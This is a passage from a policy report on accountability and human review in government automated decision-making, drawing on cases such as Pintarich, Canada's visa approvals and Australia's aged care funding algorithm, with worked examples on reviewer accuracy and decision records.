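The protection visa belongs at Level IV because the person could die if the decision is wrong, but its score might put it at Level III. Even with all 60 points for impact and type of decision, the system would need about 67 of the remaining 109 to pass 75%, and a simple rule-based program could easily score less. At Level III, a human would still make the decision, but only one outside expert would have to review the system, and it would not need Treasury Board approval.

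### Automating approvals but not refusals

Canada's immigration department, IRCC, uses software to approve the eligibility part of routine visitor visa applications from abroad, according to its *Uses of technology across the department*. An officer then checks admissibility, which covers matters such as criminal records, and makes the final decision. A work permit model for International Experience Canada, a programme for young people, does the same for "light-touch" cases, according to Global Affairs Canada's *Peer Review of the International Experience Canada Work Permit Eligibility Model*. Immigration News Canada reported that in November 2025 IRCC published its assessment of a similar model for study permit extensions, which took an average of 162 days to process.

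The main advantage is that a program never turns anyone down. Applicants with simple cases get an answer sooner, and officers have more time for the rest. The same idea can work in enforcement if software can only clear people. For example, HMRC could use payroll records to close enquiries automatically but leave every suspension to an official.

Wrong approvals still do damage. They cost public money, and a person who receives a benefit by mistake may later have to repay it. Approving a licence wrongly may endanger other people, so this approach suits low-risk permits. In Australia, for example, software can approve low-risk applications for drone noise certificates. If a programme has a fixed number of places, each automatic approval leaves one fewer for the people still waiting.

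Those people may also suffer from the sorting itself. An officer who knows that software has approved all the easy cases may be suspicious of the rest, even though an application may have been left to an officer only because its documents are unusual. IRCC (2023) recognised this risk in an assessment of its work permit tools. It trained officers not to let the sorting influence them and stated in its manual that the groups do not indicate an applicant's risk. Training may help, but an agency would learn more by sending officers some routine applications unmarked and checking whether they approve them at the usual rate.

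The gain in speed also depends on what the agency does with its staff. Suppose an office receives 1,000 applications a week, of which 700 are routine and take an officer 20 minutes each, while the other 300 take an hour each, for a total of about 533 hours. Approving the routine cases automatically saves 233 hours, or 44%. If managers cut officers' hours by 70% because software now handles 70% of applications, only 160 hours remain for 300 hours of work. People with routine cases then get an answer in seconds, but the queue for everyone else grows by 140 hours of work every week.

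## Naming the official who answers for the decision

Even when software approves an application by itself, an official has to answer for the result. Agencies often call someone "accountable" for an automated service without saying what for, and the word covers at least three duties. The system owner answers for the design of the service and every change to it. The decision-maker, who holds the legal power, answers for the decision about one person. The reviewer answers for checking the software's result. In Leah's case, the system owner would have to defend the averaging rule and the decision-maker the debt, while the reviewer would have to explain why nobody asked when the hotel closed.

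| | System owner | Decision-maker | Reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | Refuse changes and suspend the whole service | Decide the case either way, including against the software | Override the result, or pass the case to someone who can |
| Information | Error rates, complaints, tribunal rulings, legal advice | The person's evidence, and how the software reaches its results and where it goes wrong | The original records as well as the software's summary |
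| Resources | Money for testing and repairs, and staff to take over if the software stops | Legal advice, and time for difficult cases | Training, and enough time for each case |

One official can be both decision-maker and reviewer, as when a caseworker checks a recommendation and then signs it. The system owner is usually someone more senior who never sees individual cases. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency, which sets the rules for the federal government's use of AI, asks agencies in its *Accountability* guidance to consider, while they are still designing a system, whether the decision-maker will be able to disregard the system's output.

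Some agencies have not given officials the power to correct automated decisions. According to Kate Chaney MP's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026), an algorithm determined aged care funding in Australia for most of a year, and no human could override its mistakes. An official answering for those decisions could have explained them but would have had no way to correct them.

### A decision that nobody made

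An agency can also send out what looks like a decision when no official has made one. The Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018) describes an example. Joseph Pintarich had filed four years of tax returns late, and in November 2014 the tax office calculated that he owed A$1,156,787.72, of which about A$821,000 was tax and A$335,000 was interest. The law allows the tax office to cancel interest, and his accountant asked it to cancel all of his.

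Ian Celantano, an officer in Hobart, took on the request and spoke to Pintarich by phone. Celantano wrote in his note of the call that Pintarich had to pay the tax in full while the office considered the interest. Pintarich remembered Celantano telling him that if he paid by February it would "all be over and done with", and he asked for this in writing to show his bank. Celantano keyed some details into a template for bulk letters. The system produced a letter under a Deputy Commissioner's name and sent it from another location, and Celantano never read it. The letter said the office agreed to accept A$839,115.43 by 30 January 2015 and described this "payout figure" as including estimated interest. Celantano could not explain how that sentence had got there.

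Pintarich's bank relied on the letter when it lent him the money, and he paid on time. In May 2015 the tax office refused to cancel most of the interest and gave him 14 days to pay A$344,604.90. That August it told him it had sent the December letter in error. After another request, it cancelled part of the interest in 2016. Pintarich went to court, arguing that the office had already cancelled the interest in December 2014 and could not decide the matter again.

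All three appeal judges agreed that Pintarich had relied on the natural reading of the letter, but two of them, Justices Moshinsky and Derrington, still ruled against him. They held that a decision to cancel interest requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward act that expresses it. The letter was an outward act, but Celantano had reached no conclusion about the interest. He thought he was not allowed to, because an internal policy barred officers at his level from cancelling more than A$75,000, although his legal authority had no limit. There was no suggestion that anyone else, including the Deputy Commissioner named on the letter, had considered the request.

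AUSPUBLAW's *Automated Processes and Administrative Law* (2018) explains that the majority took this test from an earlier immigration case. The issue in that case was when a tribunal's decision became final, and nobody doubted that the tribunal member had thought about the decision. The majority acknowledged this difference but considered the test a fair general description of a decision.

Justice Kerr disagreed. He would have asked whether the officer was acting within the agency's normal practices, and whether the world at large would understand the result as a decision. If Celantano had dictated a letter, received it back with a mistake and signed it without checking, the tax office could not have disowned it, and Kerr saw no difference here. He wrote that the expectation of a human mental process might be "rapidly becoming an artefact of the past". The majority thought a letter was unlikely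 to differ often from what the officer intended. Kerr was sceptical, given how much officials now depend on automated systems.

Pintarich lost the appeal, was ordered to pay costs, and still owed the interest that the tax office had not cancelled. The judges had asked whether he wanted to argue that the letter formed a contract, or that the tax office could not go back on a promise he had relied on, but they refused to let him add those arguments because he had not raised them at trial. In October 2018 the High Court declined to hear a further appeal, according to The Tax Institute (2018), which argued that the tax office should treat itself as bound by its own letters.

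The majority's rule is troubling for automated services because the less thought an official gives a case, the more easily the agency can disown the letter. The rule might also harm someone who is refused, since a tribunal may have nothing to review if nobody made a decision. The majority left room for a different answer on that point by accepting that its test may not suit every issue.

Parliament can avoid the problem by specifying a decision-maker in the law. OPC's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026), the Australian drafting guidance, requires any provision for automated decisions to nominate a natural person, by position or title, who is ultimately responsible. The law typically treats whatever the system decides as that person's decision, so it no longer matters whether anybody considered it. But the nominee is usually a minister or the head of a department, and can be the agency itself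 where it is a separate legal entity. Nominating them establishes whose decision it is in law, but someone else still has to be able to explain it.

### What official rules require

The UK, Australia and the US all require agencies to name people who answer for AI, though at different levels. UK central government departments must publish a record of any algorithmic tool that deals directly with the public or significantly influences decisions about them. Under the UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2023), the record gives the role title of the senior responsible owner, ideally someone accountable for how the tool is used as well as for its technical delivery. HMRC would have had no senior responsible owner to list for its travel-data scheme. The standard is only recommended for the wider public sector, according to the UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency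 Recording Standard Hub*.

Australia's rules assign responsibility for individual AI systems. The current version of the *Policy for the responsible use of AI in government* (2025), issued by the Digital Transformation Agency (DTA), took effect on 15 December 2025 and covers most federal departments and agencies. Under the DTA's *Standard for accountability*, each agency appoints officials who answer for carrying out the policy, and each use of AI within its scope has an "accountable use case owner". This owner must assess the system's impact, monitor it and repeat the assessment when required. The agency records the owner's name and email address in an internal register, which it shares with the DTA every six months.

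The register lists four types of technology: generative AI, machine learning, natural language processing and computer vision. Robodebt's division by 26 fits none of them, so an agency running a similar scheme today might conclude that it didn't need an entry. The Attorney-General's planned framework for automated decisions could close this gap, as could Chaney's bill, which covers all automated decisions. When Chaney announced the bill, she promised transparency, human oversight and a right to review, but did not mention a named owner.

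In the US, the main federal instruction is memorandum M-25-21, issued by the White House's Office of Management and Budget in April 2025. It requires each agency to designate a Chief AI Officer. It also sets minimum practices, including impact assessments and human oversight, for AI that is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people. The Chief AI Officer can waive a practice for a particular system but must explain why in writing, so there is at least a record of who accepted the risk.

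None of these rules requires an official's name on each decision. Germany's Administrative Procedure Act generally requires a signature or name on a written decision, but it exempts decisions issued with automatic equipment. A name on every letter would add little by itself. The letter to Pintarich, for example, carried the name of someone who had not considered his request.

### The decision record

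A tribunal, or an official handling a complaint, can reconstruct a decision only if the agency recorded how it was made. *Human-AI Interaction Requirements in Public Sector Procurements* (Abbasi, Mikkonen and colleagues, 2026) proposes that systems log their inputs, outputs and reasons, together with the model version and the human role behind each action. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's guide suggests designing systems so that decision-makers have to record their reasons in a form auditors can check. For Leah's debt, a usable record might contain the following.

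| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Input data and source | Income of A$26,000 for the tax year, from the tax office; no dates of employment |
| Rule or model version | Averaging rule, version 3, in force since 1 July |
| Output | Overpayment of A$400 in each of 13 fortnights, A$5,200 in total |
| Who confirmed or changed it | Compliance officer, staff number 4471, under a delegated power to raise debts |
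| Reasons | No reply to our letter; no other evidence of earnings |
| Time | Opened 10.02, confirmed 10.03, 14 March |
| Letter | Template version and the full text sent |

Anyone reading this entry would see that the agency had no evidence of what Leah earned in any particular fortnight, and that the officer spent about a minute on the case. The agency could also use the version number to find everyone else whose debt came from the same rule.

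The last field is there because of Pintarich, whose case depended on a sentence that the responsible officer had never seen. HMRC could also have used it to find out how many parents received its 73-question letter. For generative AI, the record needs to include the output itself, because the agency may not be able to reproduce it later. If an official changes the result, the record should keep both versions, or nobody will be able to count how often the software was wrong.

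### Who may change a check, a threshold or a letter

With a written rule, the HMRC staff who dropped the early payroll check would have known whether they had the authority to do so. In its accountability guidance, the Digital Transformation Agency asks agencies to decide what assessment, review and acceptance testing they will apply when a system's use changes, but leaves the details to them. A rule for a benefits service could look like this.

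| Change | Who may approve it | What must happen first |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting a spelling mistake in a letter | Service manager | A colleague reads the finished letter |
| Asking for new information or evidence in a letter | System owner | Front-line staff and some claimants try it out |
| Removing or moving a check, or changing a threshold or date range | System owner, in writing | Staff test it on past cases, and lawyers advise |
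| Adding a data source or a new group of people | System owner and agency head | The agency repeats its impact assessment and informs any outside board that approved the scheme |
| Installing a supplier's update | System owner | The same tests as for the agency's own changes |
| Suspending the service in an emergency | Any duty manager | Nothing, but only the system owner may restart it |

The rule counts letters as part of the system because a letter can determine whether someone keeps a benefit. A parent who cannot produce the evidence required in a letter may lose the benefit even if the software and the officer both follow their instructions.

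Approval rules do not catch accidental changes. HMRC widened its search for absences by accident, so nobody would have asked for permission. To catch such a change, staff have to compare the live system with the approved version, for example by checking the dates in the first batch of matches before they open any enquiries.

Approvals also take time, and an owner who has to sign everything will either delay urgent repairs or stop reading what they sign. In the table, therefore, the service manager handles spelling mistakes, and a duty manager can stop the service without approval. When the software is wrongly stopping payments, staff need to be able to switch it off immediately, but restarting it can wait for approval.

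### What supplier contracts must secure

A system owner can do little of this if a company runs the software and the contract gives the agency no access to it. *Disclosure or Marketing* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) describes an analysis of open-records requests to 42 US agencies, which found that governments consistently lacked basic information about the systems they used, such as the underlying data or the factors each system took into account.

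Asking suppliers to volunteer the information has had limited success. Kuehnert and colleagues studied a form of 23 open questions that a coalition of US state and local governments created for AI vendors. More than 300 public bodies use it. The researchers reviewed 39 completed forms and interviewed 19 people from vendors and governments. The answers often lacked the detail on design, testing and governance that officials needed, partly because vendors treated the form as marketing or worried about legal risk and competitors. The coalition mainly checks that forms are complete, so each government has to judge the answers itself. The researchers still found the forms useful for starting a conversation with a vendor.

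A contract is stronger because the agency can enforce it. Abbasi and colleagues suggest turning each general principle into a clause that the agency can test before accepting the system. In their example of a public case-handling system, an official must be able to override every AI recommendation, and the system must log both the recommendation and the final decision. Their framework is conceptual, and they leave practical testing to later research. In its AI playbook, the UK government (2025) takes a similar approach to openness, noting that departments can write contracts that require suppliers to provide the information the transparency standard calls for.

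For a system that affects people's income or status, the contract should give the agency full logs that its own staff can read. This access should continue after the contract ends, because an appeal may come years later. The contract should also let the agency suspend the system immediately without the supplier's consent or a financial penalty. The supplier should have to announce updates in advance and wait for approval. It should also have to explain the system to a court or auditor when asked, even if it considers the design confidential.

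The power to suspend a system is of little use if the agency has no other way to handle the cases. An agency that has dismissed the staff who used to do the work will hesitate to switch off faulty software, even if the contract allows it, so the system owner's budget has to include a fallback.

### Does a named official become a scapegoat?

Some critics of named accountability fear that it will punish the wrong person. Madeleine Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, coined the term "moral crumple zone" for this. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In an automated system, she argued, the nearest human operator may absorb the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. In 1980, the political theorist Dennis Thompson described a related difficulty, the "problem of many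 hands", in which so many officials contribute to a government decision that it is hard to hold any one of them responsible.

Celantano explained himself in court over a sentence from one of what he called "hundreds of template letters around". The judgment does not identify who wrote or approved the template, or who designed a process that sent letters before the responsible officer had read them. Celantano could perhaps have asked to see the letter, but a system owner would have been far better placed to prevent the error for every taxpayer who might receive that template.

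This suggests that an agency should name the person with the power to change the system, rather than whoever last handled the case. An official who cannot suspend the service or pay for repairs would be accountable in name only, so the head of the agency should remain the owner until someone with those powers accepts the role. Records also protect the owner. An owner who was refused trained staff can use them to show who refused, and that person then has to answer for the consequences.

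Thompson argued that when many people contribute to a decision, officials can still be held responsible individually, according to what they contributed and what they could have known or done. The corruption findings on Robodebt roughly followed this approach, since they rested on specific acts by individual officials. An official can also answer for a system without being to blame for it. Someone who inherits a ten-year-old rule did not create it, but can fairly be expected to explain it, find out whether it works and stop it if it does not.

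The objection still partly applies where several people share the role. Australia's standard lets agencies divide a use case owner's accountability between business and technology teams, and lets owners delegate their tasks. This reflects how agencies work, since few officials understand both the law and the software. But it can also recreate the problem of many hands, with each team assuming the other has checked. An agency that divides the role should still give one person the final say on whether the system keeps running.

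### A name, a role or a case number

The agency does not need to publish everything it records. Officials who refuse benefits or raise debts can face threats, and publishing their names makes them easier to find outside work. In May 2023 an attacker stabbed a worker at a Services Australia office in Melbourne. The UK transparency standard calls for the owner's role title. It recommends publishing a team email address because an individual's makes targeted phishing easier and stops working when the person leaves.

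It is sensible to decide whether to publish an official's name by seniority. The names of senior officials are usually public already, and a system owner who can suspend payments to thousands of people should expect to defend the service openly. Caseworkers have less power and deal more often with angry or desperate people. A letter could therefore give the system owner's title, with the name on the agency's website, and identify the caseworker by role and staff number. The agency would keep the caseworker's name in the decision record, where a tribunal or ombudsman could obtain it.

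Giving a claimant only a case number protects staff but can leave the claimant with no one to talk to. A case number is enough if a caller can use it to go straight to the decision record and an official who can act on it. Pintarich's accountant had a more direct contact, the email address of Celantano, the officer handling the case, and got a reply the same day. But the reply didn't resolve the matter, because Celantano believed he had no authority to cancel the interest.

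## Giving reviewers the power, time and information to disagree

Celantano had more power over the interest than he realised. By contrast, Australian law forbids the officials who approve home care for older people to depart from the funding level that an algorithm calculates, even though it names those officials as the people who decide how much funding someone gets. This has applied since 1 November 2025, when the government launched Support at Home, which pays for help such as nursing, cleaning and personal care.

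### How answers become a funding level

An assessor visits or phones the older person and enters the answers in software called the Integrated Assessment Tool. A complex case can take up to three hours. The assessor can also use the tool's 11 clinically validated tests of things such as mobility and memory. An algorithm then assigns one of eight funding levels, unless it finds that the person needs only a more basic programme or does not qualify. The levels run from A$10,731 to A$78,106 a year, according to Open Forum's *Australia’s aged care algorithm comes under fire*. A separate algorithm decides how urgently the person needs the money.

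Papers that the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing released under freedom-of-information law describe three layers in the funding algorithm. The first covers what the person can do, and the second covers how well their needs are already being met. The third covers "compounding factors", which make a case more complex than others with similar abilities and support. The Aged Care Rules 2025 set out the first two layers but leave out the regression equations that make up the third and give each factor a numerical weight.

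Assessors can add notes in their own words, but the algorithm does not use them. A fact recorded only in the notes can therefore influence the support plan the assessor writes afterwards, but not the budget for it.

### The override that disappeared

Liao reported in Aged Care Guide that early departmental guidance had promised assessors an override, but the department removed it before the tool went live. Assessors had been able to override the result in a small 2022 trial with actors playing older people. The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for* reported that officials later told a Senate hearing the government had decided to remove the function in the lead-up to the 2024-25 Budget. Yet a workforce guide from May 2025, about a year after that Budget, still let assessors accept or adjust the result, according to HelloCare (2025).

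The organisations that employ the assessors reportedly learned of the change only days before the launch. The department published the revised manual on 31 October, the day before the launch. The manual limited overrides to recommendations for residential care and for short-term programmes, such as end-of-life care. Assessors could no longer use an override to move somebody from level 3 to level 4. The override function stayed in the software, and the department planned to monitor its use and raise any departures from the manual with the organisations under their contracts.

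### Who legally decides

The funding decision is automated, even though an official signs it. This official, called an assessment delegate, sets the funding level under section 78 of the Aged Care Act after the assessor finishes. But the delegate has to follow the criteria in the rules, and the department's position is that these allow no ongoing level other than the algorithm's. In its talking points for calls to assessment organisations, the department said that the assessor must accept the result.

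Senator David Pocock asked the department what the delegate was for. Julia Atkinson, an assistant secretary, said the delegate was a "check and balance" who made sure the assessor had filled in the tool properly. On her account, the human decision is to run the algorithm and confirm that the answers describe the person accurately.

That check is useful because a wrong answer about whether someone can climb stairs may cost them thousands of dollars a year. But it covers only the information that goes into the algorithm, so the delegate has nothing to correct if every answer is right and the result is still too low.

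### The department's case

The department removed discretion because it thought officials had used it unevenly. Greg Pugh, who heads its home support division, told the Senate that people with similar needs had received very different outcomes depending on where they lived and who assessed them. In 2024-25, about 20% to 25% of approvals under the previous programme were for its highest level, but in some jurisdictions the figure was as high as 60%. Differences between local populations probably don't explain a gap that large.

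Money is limited too, so a level that is too high for one person leaves less for others. In the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Radio interview with Minister Rae, ABC Radio National* (2026), aged care minister Sam Rae denied that the algorithm was a savings measure. The Inspector-General of Aged Care's *Inquiry into the Support at Home Program* (2026) accepted that the tool was meant to produce consistent assessments, but concluded that it and other features of the programme also rationed care. A government can reasonably ration a limited budget by formula, but the people it turns down need a way to show that the formula has misjudged them.

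The department also points to its testing. It collected 22,002 assessments in a live trial in 2023 and used more than 200,000 others from 2024-25 to adjust the algorithm. Taylor Fry, the consultancy that reviewed the 2023 trial, mainly considered whether the data could support a classification used alongside human funding decisions. It said that judging whether the system would work well enough to remove the human was outside its scope. Assessors also rarely used some of the clinical tests, applying the depression scale and the two incontinence scales in fewer than 3% of cases. Nobody independent had audited the actual results, according to The Nightly's *Health officials reveal no audit on algorithm which assesses older Aussies*.

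Pugh also cited the low number of review requests as a sign that the tool was working. The Medical Republic's *DoHDA to spend $18m on review of controversial assessment algorithm* reported that only 0.5% of the 212,549 people assessed since the launch, or about 1,060, had asked for a review. But people have to ask in writing within 28 days, and they may be frail or have dementia and may not know that a higher level was possible. At the hearing where Pocock questioned Atkinson, the department said it had completed 181 of about 800 reviews and changed 24 decisions, or 13%. Neither percentage is an error rate, because the first depends on who asks for a review, and the second comes from reviews that may leave a bad result in place if they apply the same rules.

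The Australian and New Zealand Society for Geriatric Medicine wrote to ministers in April 2026 that the tool did not adequately capture frailty, which it called the leading predictor of hospitalisation and death in older Australians. Ageing Australia, which represents care providers, said it had more than 150 examples of incorrect outcomes, according to Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool*. These examples show that errors happen, but not how common they are, because providers collected cases that looked wrong.

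### From a workaround to a review route

The government began to change the system in June 2026. Rae ordered a three-month review of how the tool ranks people by urgency, but Egan (2026), in *Human oversight not part of IAT review*, reported that the review would not consider human oversight. Then, from 29 June, delegates could return a finalised assessment to the assessor for correction. Previously, the software locked each assessment once the assessor finalised it. In The Medical Republic's *IAT ‘fix’ labelled workaround as DoHDA adds post-assessment editing*, Professor Kathy Eagar, a prominent critic of the tool, called the change a workaround that spared the department from admitting there was a problem.

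Editing solves the problem of the wrong answer about stairs. But an assessor who entered everything correctly and still thinks level 3 is too low can get a different result only by changing correct answers, and may be tempted to do so. The person might then receive the right care, but the algorithm would look accurate in the records, and the department would be refining it using altered answers. An open override avoids this because the record keeps the true answers, the algorithm's result and the official's reason for rejecting it.

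On 2 July the Senate passed a bill to restore the override, which would let qualified assessors replace a result if they believed the tool had underestimated a person's needs or priority. Only Labor, the governing party, voted against it. Brown explained in *Labor backs down on irreversible age care algorithm* that the bill had no realistic chance of becoming law because Labor could block it in the House of Representatives.

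Rae had claimed that the bill would cost A$6 billion to A$11 billion and add about five months to waiting times. Egan (2026), in *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm*, called these claims unsubstantiated. On the day of the vote, Rae promised a narrower change that would let delegates refer a case to the head of the department, who would have discretion over the result. He expected this to apply to a small number of people whose needs the tool did not capture neatly. His claims about cost and delay are compatible with that small number only if assessors who were free to override the tool would raise many people's levels without good reason. The department's figures on the old programme make that worry understandable, but the government could have tested it by letting some assessors override the tool and having other clinicians check their decisions.

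In August the Senate went further and passed a motion demanding that the government abolish the tool, according to The Greens' *Labor humiliation* (2026). The Commonwealth Ombudsman's report followed on 26 October and found that the department had administered the system unreasonably, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). The Ombudsman also found that the department had not complied with the two Robodebt recommendations on automation, and said that without more transparency the tool was a "technological black box".

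The department could have acted on that point earlier. Two weeks before the launch, one of its officials wrote in an internal email that independent experts could examine the algorithm because it was not a black box model. The department published information about the algorithm on 6 October 2026, nearly a year later. The Ombudsman welcomed this but said it was not yet clear whether outsiders could use the information to reproduce people's results.

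The Ombudsman recommended a law that would let delegates substitute their own decision when the algorithm's result is clinically inappropriate or not in the person's best interests. The department "noted" this recommendation and pointed to its escalation plan. The investigation makes a strong case that officials need a way to correct errors. However, the Ombudsman did not test whether the algorithm's clinical results were right or how often people received wrong ones, so the government cannot use the findings to estimate how many corrections to expect.

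In an interim report in late November, a Senate committee also called for human override, according to Yesil Science's *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (2026). Yesil Science made the fair point that an override would not fix the scoring itself. The government expects its review route for exceptional circumstances to open in January 2027. It has also commissioned an independent review of both algorithms, due in the first half of that year.

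The volume of cases will determine whether the new route works. Assessors complete more than 40,000 Support at Home assessments a month, so if delegates escalate 1% of them, the head of the department will receive over 400 in that time. That official would have to hand most of them to staff who have never met the person assessed. Letting delegates make the override themselves would be quicker. The department could keep decisions consistent by requiring written reasons, having a second official approve large increases and publishing override rates by region.

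### What counts as real review

Under the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision with no meaningful human involvement counts as solely automated, which gives the person affected additional rights, including a right to human intervention. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection, has drafted new guidance on what makes involvement meaningful. Under its existing guidance on AI, reviewers must already take an active part rather than routinely apply the system's recommendation, have the authority and competence to go against it, and weigh it against all the available data and other relevant factors.

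The Australian delegates would fail the test of authority. HMRC's officers would have passed it, since nothing obliged them to suspend a parent's Child Benefit, but they had almost no other information to weigh against the flight data. The officer who confirmed Leah's debt had the authority to disagree and could have asked for more evidence, but a minute was not enough time to do either.

The EU's AI Act divides responsibility for human oversight between the company that builds a system and the organisation that uses it. Article 14 requires the builder of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. These overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, stop the system, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations. Article 26 requires the user,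 such as a benefits agency, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither article sets a minimum time per case, but an agency that allowed its staff only one minute would struggle to show that it had supported them.

High-risk systems include those that public authorities use to judge whether people are eligible for essential benefits and services. The duties for these systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027. The Act does not cover software that only carries out rules written entirely by people, so a European Robodebt could fall outside it. Rae told the Australian parliament that there was "no artificial intelligence" in the aged care tool. Under a law like the EU's, a right to oversight could depend on that claim, even though a person assigned too low a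 level is equally affected whether or not the tool uses AI.

### What happens when people review software

Laws like these depend on people being able to recognise a machine's mistakes. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, compared 41 policies that prescribe such oversight with the research on how people use these systems. He concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight the policies call for, so the policies lend legitimacy to faulty algorithms and can shift blame onto front-line staff. Green proposed that an agency should have to justify using an algorithm at all, and produce evidence that its form of oversight works, before the public or its representatives approve the system.

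Experiments give a more mixed picture. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) ran three in the Netherlands for *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*. Participants received a prediction about a person, such as a teacher whose contract was up for renewal, and other information that conflicted with it. Some learned that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert. Automation bias should have made the algorithm group follow the prediction more often. That did not happen in any of the experiments, which involved 605 people, 904 people and 1,345 civil servants, respectively.

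People may still have trusted the algorithm too much, since they may have trusted the expert too much as well. In the second experiment, participants were also more likely to follow a prediction when it matched a stereotype about the person's group, whether it came from software or an expert. The researchers call this selective adherence. The civil servants did not show this pattern. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that a recent scandal had made them more alert to discrimination. The Dutch tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud, partly through a discriminatory algorithm. If the researchers are right, the effect may fade as people forget the scandal.

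Later experiments show that a reviewer's accuracy can depend strongly on the accuracy of the software. In 2025 the European Commission's Joint Research Centre reported on about 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany who made hiring or lending decisions with AI advice. They were as likely to follow a discriminatory system as a fair one. These were private-sector decisions, but a benefits officer reviewing one case at a time would find discrimination just as hard to see, because it usually appears only when someone compares many cases.

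In a randomised experiment from 2026, caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles answered difficult questions about food benefits. Those without help got 49% right. Those shown suggestions from a chatbot that was right at least 96% of the time got about 76%, so they rejected a good deal of correct advice. Wrong suggestions also misled them, cutting their accuracy by about two-thirds on questions that other caseworkers found easy. A general warning to trust the chatbot less would have led them to reject more correct advice. They needed a way to tell which suggestions were wrong, such as a link to the rule behind each answer.

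*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) reports a more encouraging case from real work. Staff on a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, used a risk score to help decide which reports to investigate. For a time, a technical fault made the software show some wrong scores. The staff did not know about the fault, but they were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong. They had talked to the caller and could look up the family's records, so they had their own grounds for doubting it.

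A near miss in British social care shows the value of first-hand knowledge. A social worker told the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, that an AI tool had summarised a conversation as indicating suicidal thoughts, although the client had never mentioned any. The social worker noticed the error because they had been in the conversation. A manager who read only the summary would have had no reason to question it, and the claim could have stayed in the client's file and influenced later decisions. Agencies that use AI summaries should therefore keep the recording or original notes for as long as the summary, and have the worker who was present check the summary before anyone else relies on it.

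### How much review is worth its time

Suppose an agency makes 20,000 automated decisions a year, and 800 of them (4%) are wrong. Officials review every decision and catch 40% of the errors, which corrects 320 and leaves 480. They also wrongly change 1% of the 19,200 correct decisions, which adds 192 new errors and brings the total to 672. At six minutes per case, the agency has spent 2,000 hours to reduce the total by 128, or almost 16 hours for each error.

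The officials catch 40% of the errors, but their review reduces the total by only 16% because they also wrongly change 1% of the correct decisions, which are much more common. If they wrongly changed 1.7%, the review would leave slightly more errors than it found.

The agency could spend the same 2,000 hours on 4,000 cases, at 30 minutes each. The table below assumes that the extra time lets officials catch 70% of the errors they see, while they still wrongly change 1% of the correct decisions. The middle column also assumes that the agency can pick out risky cases well enough to include 500 of the 800 errors.

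| | All 20,000 cases | 4,000 risky cases | 4,000 random cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes per case | 6 | 30 | 30 |
| Errors among the cases reviewed | 800 | 500 | 160 |
| Errors caught | 320 | 350 | 112 |
| Correct decisions spoiled | 192 | 35 | 38 |
| Errors left in all 20,000 | 672 | 485 | 726 |

Longer reviews work much better than quick ones here if the agency chooses the right cases, but worse if it chooses at random. Under these assumptions, longer reviews work better only if the 4,000 cases, a fifth of the total, contain at least 237 of the 800 errors, or about 30%.

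Good reasons to review a case include missing data, a conflict between two records, a large drop in someone's payment and a note that the software ignored. The software's confidence score is a poor guide by itself. The averaging rule would have rated its result for Leah as completely certain. The agency should also review a small random sample. This corrects few errors, but without it the agency will never learn about the 300 mistakes in the cases it considered safe.

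Some errors do more harm than others, but the table weights them all equally. An agency might accept more wrong approvals in return for fewer wrong refusals, and could do so by reviewing only decisions that reduce or stop someone's support. Officials could then spend the whole 2,000 hours on cases where a mistake might leave a person without food or care.

Managers also have to protect the time they allow for review. If an official has a target of ten cases an hour and each disagreement requires a written report, agreeing with the software is the only way to meet the target. The agency can reduce this pressure by asking for a short reason for each decision, whether the official agrees or disagrees, and by excluding difficult cases from the target.

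### Testing the reviewers

An agency can measure what share of errors its reviewers catch only if it has cases where it already knows the answer. It can get these by mixing realistic test cases, each with a known mistake, into the normal work. Similarly, airport security software adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. Staff should know that tests take place but not which cases are tests, and the system must block test cases from producing letters or payments.

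Test errors may also keep reviewers alert. *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe and colleagues, 2005) reports an experiment in which people looked for objects in cluttered pictures. Participants missed 7% of the objects when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one in a hundred did. Reading a benefits file is a different task, but an official who has approved 200 correct results in a row probably also expects the next one to be correct.

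If a team catches 20 of 50 planted errors, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 26% to 54%. That is enough to show a serious problem but not to rank individual officials. Planted errors also don't measure how many correct decisions the team wrongly overrides. Measuring that requires a second experienced official to check a sample of the overrides without knowing who made them.

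The override rate, the share of results that reviewers change, takes less work to collect but is easy to misread. A rate near zero may mean that the software is excellent or that nobody is really checking. In the example, the officials reviewing all 20,000 cases change 512 results, or 2.6%, and more than a third of those changes are mistakes. The rate would be the same if all 512 changes were correct. It becomes useful when the agency compares it with an independent estimate of the software's errors, or finds that one office overrides ten times as often as another with similar cases.

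Agencies can also hide the software's result in some cases until the official has reached a decision. If officials disagree with the software in 8% of these cases but override it in only 1% of the others, its result is probably influencing them. Hiding the result makes reviews take longer, so it suits a sample of cases better than the whole workload.

Repeated overrides for the same reason can also point to a fault in the software, which the system owner can fix for everyone. Australia's health department planned to monitor overrides from the first day of Support at Home, but mainly to find assessors using the function outside the limits in the manual. When senators later asked how many times delegates had challenged the algorithm's result, the department's officials could not say.

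## Explaining decisions and escalating errors quickly

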